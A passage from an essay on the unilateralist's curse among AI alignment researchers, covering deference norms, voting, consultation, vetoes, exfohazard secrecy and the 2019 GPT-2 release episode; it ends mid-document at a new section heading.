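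Greed or optimism alone can't explain these results. Cohen and Li describe an experiment in which Holt and Sherman could make buyers offer either too much or too little by changing the range of possible values. The buyers made the same reasoning error in both cases. Other recent experiments trace much of the winner's curse to difficulty with contingent thinking, which means working out what would be true if a particular event occurred. In one of them, participants bid against computer players that copied the participants' own past behaviour. The results are evidence against the idea that bidders go wrong simply because they hold false beliefs about how their rivals behave.

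A researcher needs this kind of contingent thinking to value a project in the case where their own choice decides whether it goes ahead. They have to imagine that everyone else has declined, ask why, and revise an estimate that already feels complete.

Knowing about the curse may not be enough to correct for it. Thaler distinguishes bidders who overlook the winner's curse from those who know about it but underestimate how much they need to adjust. In an auction with more rivals, a bidder must offer more to win but also has more reason to distrust a winning estimate. The model of the unilateralist's curse has no pressure to beat rivals, because its agents don't care who starts a good project, but researchers competing for credit do face that pressure. A team that hears of four rivals may hurry to publish, even though the number of rivals is a reason for caution if none of them has published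 yet.

There is also evidence that people can reason well in these situations, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* concludes from it that people behave quite rationally in various settings. The post cites Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), who found that individuals in experimental juries did respond to the odd incentives that unanimity creates, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. It also cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that companies bid impressively rationally in federal auctions.

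An oil company bids for many leases and learns what each was worth by drilling. Researchers who publish a disputed method lack these advantages and may never learn whether it did more good than harm. More than three years after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano and Ngo still disagreed about RLHF, one of the most closely studied methods in the field.

Professional experience doesn't always carry over to new settings, either. Cohen and Li describe a 1989 experiment in which construction managers who bid for contracts did no better than students in laboratory auctions. The managers had probably learned rules of thumb that suited their industry but did not apply them in the laboratory. The experimenters expected the curse to be worst in new markets and in markets where participants come and go too quickly to learn. A young research field with many newcomers fits this description. Expertise in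 machine learning is therefore a weak reason to expect researchers to correct for the curse, even if it makes their first estimates more accurate.

Armstrong argues that formal reasoning about the curse matters most where past experience is least useful, and he is probably right that people need it most there. But the auction experiments suggest that people learn to make the correction mainly through experience, so they are least likely to make it in those cases.

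### Using the correction in research

A researcher can use the idea without calculating a threshold. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends asking whether others have already thought of a project and, if so, why none of them has gone ahead. This is an informal way to consider the decisive case. The essay also suggests requiring more confidence or a larger expected benefit than usual, but notes that this gives little guidance on how much more.

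Another approach is to make fewer mistakes. In one of the essay's examples, ten organisations each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful initiative, so the chance that all ten hold back is only 35%. If each searches its own plan for flaws and this lowers its error rate to 7%, the chance rises to 48%. If outsiders also criticise the plans and the error rate falls to 3%, it rises to 74%. The error rates are invented, but they show why better private judgement has a limited effect when many people can act.

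The correction may be easiest to apply to timing. A researcher who would release a method long before anyone else has a reason to think they are acting too early. Supposing that everyone else is waiting gives them less reason to hold back later, when others are nearly ready to go ahead. A researcher who is unsure can therefore postpone a project instead of abandoning it. Delay does little harm if the project would be almost as useful a year later, but a safety method that companies need before their next release may lose most of its value.

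Armstrong similarly does not treat the curse as a reason to abandon every disputed project. His only advice to large technology companies with a potentially harmful product is not to rely on their first judgement. Smaller companies have less need to worry, because regulators can more easily deal with their products afterwards.

The essay on digital minds adds that considering only the case where one's own choice is decisive can mislead. Sometimes several people's actions make a difference together when none does alone, and one person's choice may be evidence about what similar people will choose. The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway fails for the same reason when every group uses it.

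A researcher working alone will find other groups' inaction the hardest thing to interpret. The calculations above assume that every group that has not acted considered the project and rejected it. Suppose that a group with a favourable, 75% accurate signal knows that four others have not acted, and that good and harmful projects are equally common. If all four considered the project and would have acted on a favourable signal, the probability that it is good is about 4%. If each had only a 20% chance of having considered it, the probability is 66%. Inaction can therefore be a strong reason to stop or almost no reason, and the researcher may have to ask the other groups whether they considered the project.

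## Norms of deferring to other researchers

Suppose a researcher learns that the other four groups all considered the project and rejected it, but still thinks they are wrong. Under the principle of conformity, the researcher should become less likely to go ahead, by enough to lift the curse. As Bostrom and colleagues define it, a policy lifts the curse if a group whose members all followed it could expect to start neither too many projects nor too few. The principle also covers vetoes, so a person who could block a project that everyone else supports should become less likely to block it.

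People can follow the principle by correcting their own estimates, the approach that *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explores, or by sharing evidence until they agree. Bostrom and colleagues expect both methods to fall short in many cases, so they also propose norms for people who still disagree.

### Deferring in belief and in action

A researcher can defer to colleagues in belief, by adopting their opinion of a project, or in action, by going along with their decision while keeping a different opinion. Bostrom and colleagues' norms require only deference in action, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Under these norms, the fifth group would leave its method unpublished but could go on arguing that the others are mistaken.

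Independent opinions make a group's decision reliable. If four of the five groups adopted the fifth's opinion before voting, the vote would approve a harmful project worth −1 in 16% of cases instead of 3%, because it would reflect only one judgement. A commenter on Hornbein's *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good* (2020), who advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", makes a similar point about forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that when forecasters who seldom agree do agree, their shared answer deserves even more confidence. This works only if they have seriously considered that the group might be wrong.

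Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with different moral theories can accept, for different reasons, a norm of holding back from a project they sincerely believe is good. A rule consequentialist, who judges actions by the rules that would work best if people generally accepted them, could treat it as a moral principle. Others could use it as a guide to doing what they already have reason to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz defends the authority of law in this way, arguing that people should accept an authority if they would then act on their own reasons more successfully. In the example, where a project is worth +1 or −1, a group that trusts its own judgement is right 84% of the time and a majority of the five is right 97% of the time, so a group that cares about the outcome does better by following the majority.

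But a researcher who accepts this argument should also doubt their own opinion. If good and harmful projects are equally common and the groups' errors are independent, a project that one group favours and four oppose has less than a 1% chance of being good. Each researcher still needs to form an independent judgement from their own evidence and report it to the others, but they can reach a different overall conclusion after hearing the others' judgements. Deferring in action while keeping one's own opinion is most useful when people can't agree on how much weight the others' opinions deserve, perhaps because their threat models differ.

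### Ways for a group to decide

The simplest norm is to let one arbitrary person decide. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the tallest person able to start the project. That person goes ahead if they think the project would do more good than harm, and everyone else holds back. This removes the group's bias because height has nothing to do with optimism. The tallest person can still misjudge the project, though, and Bostrom and colleagues think people are very unlikely to accept such a rule. Researchers might more readily accept a decision by the most senior among them, but seniority could be related to optimism if people advance by publishing.

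Under a majority vote, at least three of the five groups must favour the project. Each has a 0.159 chance of mistakenly favouring one worth −1, so the chance that the vote approves it is

10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ ≈ 0.03

The terms cover the cases where three, four and five groups are mistaken. By the same calculation, a project worth +1 passes about 97% of the time. The table's last column is based on the assumption that half of all projects are worth +1 and half −1.

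| How the five groups decide | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project is missed | Average value per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary group decides | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |

The vote misses more good projects than unilateral action does, but it prevents many more harmful ones. It also reduces the effect of individual biases, as long as those biases are at least partly independent.

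A vote ignores how good or bad people think a project is. Suppose three groups estimate its value at +0.2 and two estimate it at −3. The project wins the vote 3–2, although the average estimate is about −1.1. This is a serious problem when the dispute is about a small chance of an extreme disaster, because the people who take that chance seriously may be in the minority.

A vote also works only if people abide by it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each cool the planet. Four agree to follow a majority vote, but the fifth wants to vote and still act on its own judgment whatever the result. With the error rates above, one such participant raises the risk that a harmful project goes ahead from 3% to 17%. Bostrom and colleagues think it might be unfair to let the fifth country influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and that excluding it could encourage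 countries to comply. But exclusion would not directly reduce the risk, which stays at 17% if the remaining four need three votes to approve the project.

When people cannot hold a vote, they can try to predict its result. Under another of Bostrom and colleagues' norms, someone starts a project if and only if they think most of those able to start it would vote in favour. Read literally, this norm would require a researcher who thinks a project is harmful to start it if the others seem to approve. Under a more cautious version, researchers go ahead only if they favour the project themselves and expect a majority to approve.

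Deferring to a predicted vote needs no communication, but it depends on good predictions. If each group that favours the project predicts the vote correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the cautious version lets the harmful project go ahead in about 10% of cases. But people tend to overestimate how widely others share their views. Suppose that a group in favour always recognises a real majority for the project but, when there isn't one, wrongly predicts it half the time. The risk is then 34%, still well below 58%.

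Researchers can also follow an existing law, custom or institution that prevents people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from biology. In 2003, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse, though they had no legal duty to do so. The agreement followed two studies, one on mousepox and one on making poliovirus artificially, that some thought could help people develop biological weapons. According to Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 draft, journals used the screening procedure again for two studies that made bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets.

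If no suitable institution exists, researchers can create one. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research by consensus, without a majority vote.

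Armstrong, drawing on the political writer Edmund Burke, argues that institutions deserve some trust because they have adapted to past problems and so may contain wisdom that no single person has. This reason is weaker in a young field. *Informal leadership structures and AI safety* describes authority in AI safety as largely informal. Many people regard a job at Anthropic, or better still a declined offer of one, as proof of legitimacy. Others believe that people connected with Constellation, a research centre, largely control which work is fashionable, though Constellation has never claimed that power. A researcher who wanted to defer to the field's institutions could defer to influential people but would find few rules to follow.

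Even a clear law may only move the problem from researchers to governments. If researchers everywhere obey their own country's laws, the government with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

### Who gets a vote

Calculations about voting assume that everyone knows who the voters are. Under Bostrom and colleagues' norms, the voters are the people able to start the project, who are often fairly easy to identify. But people who think a project is harmful have little reason to learn how to do it, so the voters will tend to favour it.

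Suppose twenty groups are considering a new line of research whose true value is −1. About three think it is good and seventeen think it is harmful. If 90% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents develop the skills to do it, about three supporters and two opponents will be capable of the research. A vote among these five will probably approve it, although the original twenty opposed it by 17 to 3. The same problem could arise in the dispute over training models on their own internals, because the groups best able to do this are mostly those that chose to work on it.

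Giving all safety researchers a vote would include a project's opponents who never developed the skills to carry it out, but it is unclear who counts as a safety researcher. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* lists several circles that care about existential risk but are separate from the one many of the summit's guests came from. These include campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people at Anthropic, who tend to view racing to build AI more favorably. The result of a vote could depend on how many people from each circle took part. The commenter also considers only a few people in each circle to be key thinkers and objects to averaging everyone's answers. If that is right, a larger poll might be less informative than a smaller one.

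Large numbers can also mislead when many people defer to the same person. A different commenter on Hornbein's post imagines that 90% of a population take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. The other 10% follow many different gurus, who all agree that the first is wrong. The first guru's followers would win any vote, even though they contribute only one judgement between them and the minority contributes several.

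A moral argument also supports including everyone the project would affect in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues describe a project that any of three people could start. Two of them approve of it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect believe it would do harm. Letting only the three decide seems wrong. Alignment research might affect everyone alive, so by this argument the whole public should have a say.

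Whether this would also produce better decisions depends on how well the public can judge the project, because a large vote can magnify a slight tendency to be right or wrong. Suppose 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of judging the project correctly, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

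Outsiders may also lack information that nobody can safely give them. Bostrom and colleagues return to the scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air. These scientists cannot ask the public whether to release the method without revealing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists could instead imagine people who already knew the method and ask whether most of them would vote to release it in a world where it was still secret. But the scientists have to guess the answer, and they may well imagine a public that agrees with them.

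Restricting the vote to people who can act may also strengthen those who already have too much power. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any one of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as that seems best to him, whatever the others think. The same concern applies if a few AI companies are the only voters on a project. A norm of deferring to one another could stop one company from taking a reckless step, but it could also stop one from revealing something the others would prefer to hide.

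### Ruthenis's rule on exfohazards

Thane Ruthenis proposed a norm specifically for alignment researchers in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*. An exfohazard is information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous once widely known. The main example is an insight into how to make AI more capable. The word comes from *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info*, which objected to using "infohazard" both for this and for information that harms the person who learns it.

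Suppose that Alice tells a colleague about an idea and warns that it could be dangerous. The warning makes no sense on the colleague's own threat model, because the idea seems wrong or trivial. Ruthenis argues that the colleague should still keep the idea secret. Somebody's threat model is roughly correct, but nobody knows whose, and it probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone else. If researchers feel free to repeat anything that is harmless on their own model, either the truly dangerous information will leak or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

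One commenter points out that many people would keep a colleague's secret anyway. Another explains that the rule may still be necessary because someone who thinks an exfohazard's danger is imaginary may see no reason to stay silent. People let the owner of a personal secret decide whether to share it because it is the owner's discomfort that makes it sensitive, whereas an exfohazard is supposed to be dangerous in itself.

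The rule makes an exception for information that researchers already knew or later discover for themselves. Otherwise, a stranger in the street could stop someone from mentioning birds for life by announcing that birds are an exfohazard. The exception means that telling a researcher about a danger does not make them more likely to spread it. Ruthenis admits that the researcher could still use the idea in their own work, or that the idea could unconsciously steer them towards research that leads to the same discovery, which they would then wrongly regard as independent. One commenter suggests making the exception a matter of degree, so that someone who would have found the idea a week later must keep it secret for a week.

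Another commenter read the rule as requiring everyone to respect anybody's fears. On that reading, if Alice freely shares her research and an unrelated researcher, Bob, thinks it dangerous, everyone who heard it from Alice would have to keep quiet. The commenter called this "a terrible policy", since somebody will consider almost anything an exfohazard. The most fearful person would then decide for the whole field, as in the veto version of the curse.

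Ruthenis clarified that only the person who shared the information can bind the listener, so Bob has no say over Alice's research. This answers most of the objection, but a fearful person could still gain a lot of power by being the first to have many ideas and telling them to everyone. A researcher who dislikes this can refuse to hear a secret, but that would lead to the isolation Ruthenis wanted to avoid.

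The rule gives the decision to whoever had the idea, but otherwise works much like letting the tallest person decide. Suppose one group discovers a method worth −1, recognises the danger and tells the other four in confidence. If each of the four publishes whenever it thinks this would be good, there is a 50% chance that at least one does. The rule prevents such leaks if everyone obeys it, but it also keeps a good method secret when the discoverer is too pessimistic. It is better at protecting trust between colleagues than at protecting the world from an idea that many people can have. If all five groups discover the method independently, the rule does not restrict any of them, and the risk is again 58%.

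Leake (2024), a co-founder of the research organisation Orthogonal, calls for more secrecy in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. Leake argues that virtually any idea about AI could be an exfohazard, meaning that it does harm if widely known, because it is hard to tell which ideas will make things better. An aligned superintelligence is much harder to build than an unaligned one, and many more people, with far greater resources, work on AI capabilities than on alignment. The history in *What just happened?* gives some support to this concern. Leake also suspects that telling the public how powerful AI is does more harm than good, because one strong group deciding to build it is enough to kill everyone.

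If researchers published nothing, the curse would have fewer chances to arise, but they would also find it harder to correct one another. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses a narrower proposal, in which researchers would share new threat models only with people well placed to act on them. The concern is that AI systems could learn about new kinds of harm from online discussions in their training data. The post notes that outsiders would then find it harder to work on the risks that leading groups take most seriously. They would also be less able to judge whether a disputed project was dangerous, so their votes would be less useful.

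### The historical objection

Many people we now admire acted against the wishes of those around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials, he would have had to keep the papers secret. In 2013 they also conceded that their principle could seem to require Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. They called this implication "embarrassing" and dropped the example from the 2016 paper.

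Hornbein concludes from such cases that the curse does more good than harm. He also cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape; and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or promotion. Hornbein thinks a principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

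Several of these people were not in a unilateralist situation. In the model, everyone wants the same outcome, but Tubman and Schindler were opposing people with very different aims. A commenter on Hornbein's post makes the same point about Ellsberg, because many officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether many other people could have done what Galileo did. Semmelweis is a better example, since other doctors presumably wanted their patients to live too. But a hospital could try handwashing and stop if it failed, so a mistake would have done little lasting damage.

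Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg's leak. This is plausible, but it shows how much the result depends on who votes. Someone who already believes a leak is justified can look for a group of voters who would approve it.

They also suspect that people remember successful rebels better than failed ones. Unilateral action might have failed more often than it succeeded, while its successes were more extreme. They do not count the cases, so this is only a reason to distrust examples of successful rebels as evidence for acting alone.

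Even if unilateral action has done more good than harm, the 2013 draft suggests that this could be luck. A gambler who bets irrationally can still win, and many bets can win together if they all depend on the same thing. People who defied authority to pursue science were in effect making one large bet that science would benefit humanity. If they were just lucky, we should adopt the principle of conformity now.

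Past societies may instead have been far too deferential, and the curse may have partly corrected this. If so, removing the curse while people remain too deferential would make matters worse. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount without thinking about it, in which case consciously trying to conform would make them too cautious. Suppose fear of disapproval already makes each of the five groups act only on estimates above 1.13, the best threshold for a group of that size. All five would then pass up a good project worth +1 about 5% of the time. If a new norm doubled the threshold, they would pass it up 58% of the time.

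In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants went ahead too often, which is evidence against the idea that people already conform enough. But the participants had no colleagues who could deny them a job or a grant, so the experiments may have left out much of the pressure that Hornbein describes.

Bostrom and colleagues think the pressure to conform has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win honours for being original and first. Kulveit's account of alignment research fits this, since his group received almost no credit for keeping its ideas to itself. Researchers might still feel pressure to choose fashionable subjects, so they could conform too much when choosing what to study and too little when deciding whether to publish.

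Past successes may also be a poor guide to technologies that could cause permanent damage. One commenter on Hornbein's post argues that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could end human history. Another replies that people in every age could have said their own time was different. Even if that is true, a long run of harmless mistakes is weak evidence about a project whose failure no one would survive to record.

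Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but thinks that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone play only a minor part. Neither point applies easily to alignment research, where informed people disagree about what the dangers are and well-meaning researchers helped to develop some of the most disputed methods. Hornbein would prefer critics to argue about a project's specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule. That is good advice for changing a colleague's mind, but Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF in great detail and still disagreed.

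## Consulting others before acting, and the risk of vetoes

Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF after companies had already adopted it. Researchers who consult others before starting a project can hear such arguments while they can still change the plan. They can also learn why colleagues favour or oppose the project, whereas deferring to colleagues only requires knowing whether they favour it.

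Suppose each of five groups is deciding whether to publish a method. They all know of a benefit worth +3, and each has noticed a different harm worth −1 that the other four have missed. Each group therefore values the project at +2. They would approve it whether they took a majority vote, averaged their estimates, or let any one group decide. But the five harms add up to −5, so the project's true value is −2. The groups can discover this only by telling one another their reasons.

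Discussing reasons can also reveal that several people are relying on the same evidence. If three of the five groups oppose a project because of one experiment, and a fourth knows that the experiment was faulty, a vote would stop the project. If the groups discussed their reasons first, the fourth could explain the fault and the other three might withdraw their objections.

Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning "a first line of defense" against the curse. With the error rates used earlier, five groups that pool everything they know and act on their joint estimate would start a harmful project worth −1 about 1.3% of the time, compared with 3% if they decided by majority vote.

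### A procedure for consulting

A researcher should decide in advance how many people to ask and what answers would stop the project. Otherwise, the researcher may keep asking until the answers are favourable. Suppose a project is worth −1, and the researcher goes ahead as soon as supporters outnumber opponents. The first person asked will mistakenly support it 16% of the time, and asking more people can raise the risk of going ahead to 19%. If the researcher instead asks five people and follows the majority, the risk is 3%.

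The group doesn't have to be large. A majority of three people would approve the harmful project 7% of the time, and a majority of nine only 0.7%. But these figures hold only if people's errors are independent, so adding one person with a different threat model is usually better than adding several who share the researcher's own.

It makes sense to first consult people who already know the idea or could easily find it, because telling them adds little danger. They can also say whether they considered the project and rejected it, which a researcher cannot tell from their inaction. The researcher can then consult people with other threat models and specialists in the harm that critics fear. If the project would undo someone else's precaution, the researcher should ask that person why they took it. A public announcement should come last, since nobody can withdraw it.

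Before hearing what the others think, each person should write down whether they would go ahead, how much good or harm they expect, their main reason, and whether they worked that reason out themselves or heard it from someone else. They can then exchange reasons and answer again. Comparing the two sets of answers may show whether people changed their minds because of a new fact or because a senior colleague spoke.

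The researcher should also write down which findings would change the plan. For example, a team might agree to hold back a training method if anyone shows that it makes deception harder to detect. Some objections concern only one part of a project, so the team can ask whether objectors would accept a delay or a less detailed paper.

### Where consultation falls short

Consultation takes time, and a researcher may not know who else could do the project. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 after withholding its language model GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company spoke with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It found these conversations difficult because they involved unreleased systems and it was unclear whom to contact in each organisation.

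People may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments. Bostrom and colleagues note that this often happens even when everyone knows the obviously relevant facts. The group then needs another way to decide, such as a vote. The discussion may still have helped by correcting factual mistakes, but people who have influenced one another no longer provide independent judgements.

The most serious difficulty with consultation is that describing the project can itself be dangerous. Suppose a researcher tells 20 people about a dangerous method in confidence, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 33%, compared with 10% if the researcher tells only five people. Consultation can even create a unilateralist situation, because someone who learns how a method works may be able to use or publish it.

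A researcher can reduce this danger by describing what the method would do without explaining how it works. But advisers then have to trust the researcher's account of its effects, which may be wrong. They also can't suggest a safer version of a method they haven't seen.

### How objections become vetoes

A cautious person might decide against a project if they can find a certain number of people who think it is harmful. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that this rule creates the opposite curse if it ignores how many people are in favour.

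Suppose a researcher asks 20 people about a good project worth +1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so on average about three will object. The table shows how often the researcher makes each kind of mistake under different rules.

| Objections that stop the project, out of 20 people | Good project is stopped | Harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | less than 0.01% |
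| 3 | 64% | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | 20% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.04% | less than 0.01% |
| 16 | less than 0.01% | 20% |
| 18 | less than 0.01% | 64% |

The rule works well when the number of objections needed to stop a project is about half the number of people asked, which makes it almost the same as a majority vote. If the number is much smaller, the researcher abandons too many good projects, and if it is much larger, too many harmful ones go ahead.

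If a fixed number of objections is enough to stop a project, consulting more people also makes a researcher more likely to abandon a good one. With a threshold of three objections, a researcher will abandon a good project 3% of the time after asking five people, 20% of the time after asking ten, and 96% of the time after asking 40. If the judgements are independent, three objections are strong evidence that a project is harmful when only three people were asked, but strong evidence that it is good when 40 were asked.

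Consultation can turn into a veto even if no rule grants one. When one person objects strongly, going ahead can feel irresponsible, whatever the others have said. People are also more likely to criticise a researcher for a project that went wrong than for not starting a good one. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, call the result the bureaucrat's curse. It is the version of the unilateralist's curse in which a single person can block a project rather than start one.

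Counting only strong objections can still leave a substantial chance that someone vetoes a good project. Suppose a person can stop the project only if they estimate its value at below −1. If its true value is +1, each person has about a 2% chance of making an error that large. Among 20 people, the chance that at least one does so is 37%.

Objectors can also stop a project by making it harder to continue. The term "heckler's veto" originally referred to opponents stopping a speech by disrupting it or making others fear trouble. A critic of a research project might similarly threaten to stir up public outrage or damage the researcher's reputation. The bureaucrat's curse can arise even when every objector is honest and polite.

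If explaining a danger would help people cause it, an expert may have to say "don't publish this" without giving a reason. That warning can be hard to tell from an objection by someone who simply dislikes the project. One solution is for the expert to explain the danger privately to a few people whom both sides trust. They can then vote on whether the warning is convincing, so that no single reader can block publication.

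These informal vetoes mainly restrain people who ask for advice. A researcher who consults nobody will hear no objections and can go ahead with the same project. If careful researchers give up whenever somebody objects, disputed projects will increasingly be done by people who don't consult anyone.

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said that the company would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious use and release a much smaller one. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, while the smallest had 124 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says that OpenAI worried people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others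 in emails and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI planned to release the models in stages so that it could study the risks of each size before releasing the next.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version of the largest model. On 6 June, Leahy (2019) published *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, explaining why he intended to release his model on 1 July and asking anyone who thought he was wrong to try to change his mind.

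*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, reconstructs the episode from interviews with Leahy and others. Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was withholding the model out of corporate greed, and the mystery around the model made him more eager to copy it. He spent about 200 hours on the project and used computing power he valued at around $43,000, which Google provided free. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same with enough computing power.

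Leahy heard from AI researchers, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about motherhood, and he thought most people who responded wanted him to release the model. He also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model, using Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but was still inclined to release the model.

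Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris did not think releasing this model would do much direct harm, but he argued that OpenAI was trying to establish a custom of taking time over risky releases, which would matter much more when AI systems became dangerous. Leahy agreed immediately. He did not want to become the famous example of someone who broke that custom, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

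Leahy also learned from the discussions that he had overestimated his copy. In his *Addendum* (2019), he admitted that he had tested it badly and that, with OpenAI's help, he now knew it was much weaker than the original. On three standard measures of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it could write as well as even the smallest GPT-2. He still held it back because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and because releasing it would undermine what he had said about caution.

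Leahy changed his mind because of an argument he had not considered. Most of the people who responded would probably have voted for release, though they were a self-selected group and many had no special knowledge of the risks. The main advantage of consultation over deference is that it can turn up new arguments, but this also means that the outcome can depend on who happens to get in touch. Shlegeris, who made the argument, reportedly would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had approached OpenAI privately instead of announcing his plan publicly.

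Shlegeris's argument could also give any colleague a veto if it obliged researchers to respect that colleague's fears, however harmless the present project. A commenter saw the same problem in Ruthenis's rule on exfohazards. The argument is stronger as a case for delay. Leahy wanted researchers who were unsure about a danger to be able to take their time without ridicule, which does not require others to wait forever.

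### What followed

The company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's release policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the largest versions of Grover, a similar model that generated news articles. Their lead author told Shevlane that keeping such models from researchers who could develop defences was more dangerous.

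In August 2019, OpenAI reported that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released one that performed nearly as well as the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that so many people could copy GPT-2 that withholding their version would achieve little, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply, but they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team.

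In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model called CTRL, which undid OpenAI's precaution. The company's researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and civil society groups, but they had not contacted OpenAI's policy team either.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* presents this as the last step of the original plan, but someone at the company told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed malicious users by about four to seven months. Leahy's restraint can account for at most about ten weeks of that delay, because the Brown students then released their model. It probably accounts for less, because his copy was so weak.

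By then, OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was building tools for it. They warned that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe. The lack of visible misuse suggests that an earlier release would have done little harm, although the delay may also have given people time to prepare.

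In July 2020, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and make it openly available. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest open-source language model. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that safety researchers need direct access to large models, and that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 occurred when OpenAI published the paper showing that such a model was possible. The group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

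Leahy had therefore not become opposed to open models in general. EleutherAI also discussed the risks at length before going ahead, but its members had joined a project whose purpose was to build such a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be. A vote limited to people able to do a project tends to favour it for the same reason.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by then anyone could train a similar model for about $20. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has since suggested that its fears about misuse were excessive, and its former policy lead Miles Brundage accused it of rewriting history. The falling cost shows that withholding GPT-2 could only delay the spread of such models, but not whether the delay was worthwhile in 2019, when nobody knew how people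 would use them.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

The American microbiologists who paused their recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference had agreed to stop as a group, which gave them more control over what happened next than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2. OpenAI made that decision alone and then had to persuade others to cooperate. In March 2019 it helped organise a dinner on publication norms, but Shevlane reports that the guests could not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them.

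Outsiders could also copy GPT-2 more easily than they could do recombinant DNA research. OpenAI had published much of the code, and Google was giving away the computing power. An agreement among the leading laboratories would not have covered Leahy or the two students at Brown. Recombinant DNA research required biological materials and laboratory skills, so the scientists who met at Asilomar probably included a larger share of the people able to do it.

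The microbiologists also planned for their pause to end. Consensus can give every participant a veto, and one determined opponent might have prolonged such a pause indefinitely. But the guidelines they agreed on at Asilomar set out the conditions under which research should proceed, so a worried scientist could ask for stricter precautions instead of a ban.

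## Funders and laboratories as gatekeepers

The microbiologists at Asilomar had to persuade one another, but a funder can stop a project by refusing to pay for it, and a laboratory can stop its own staff from publishing. Either one takes the decision away from the most optimistic researcher, even if no researcher corrects their own estimate or consults anyone. How much this helps depends on how well the gatekeeper judges projects, what it wants, and whether a refused project can continue elsewhere.

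### One funder or several

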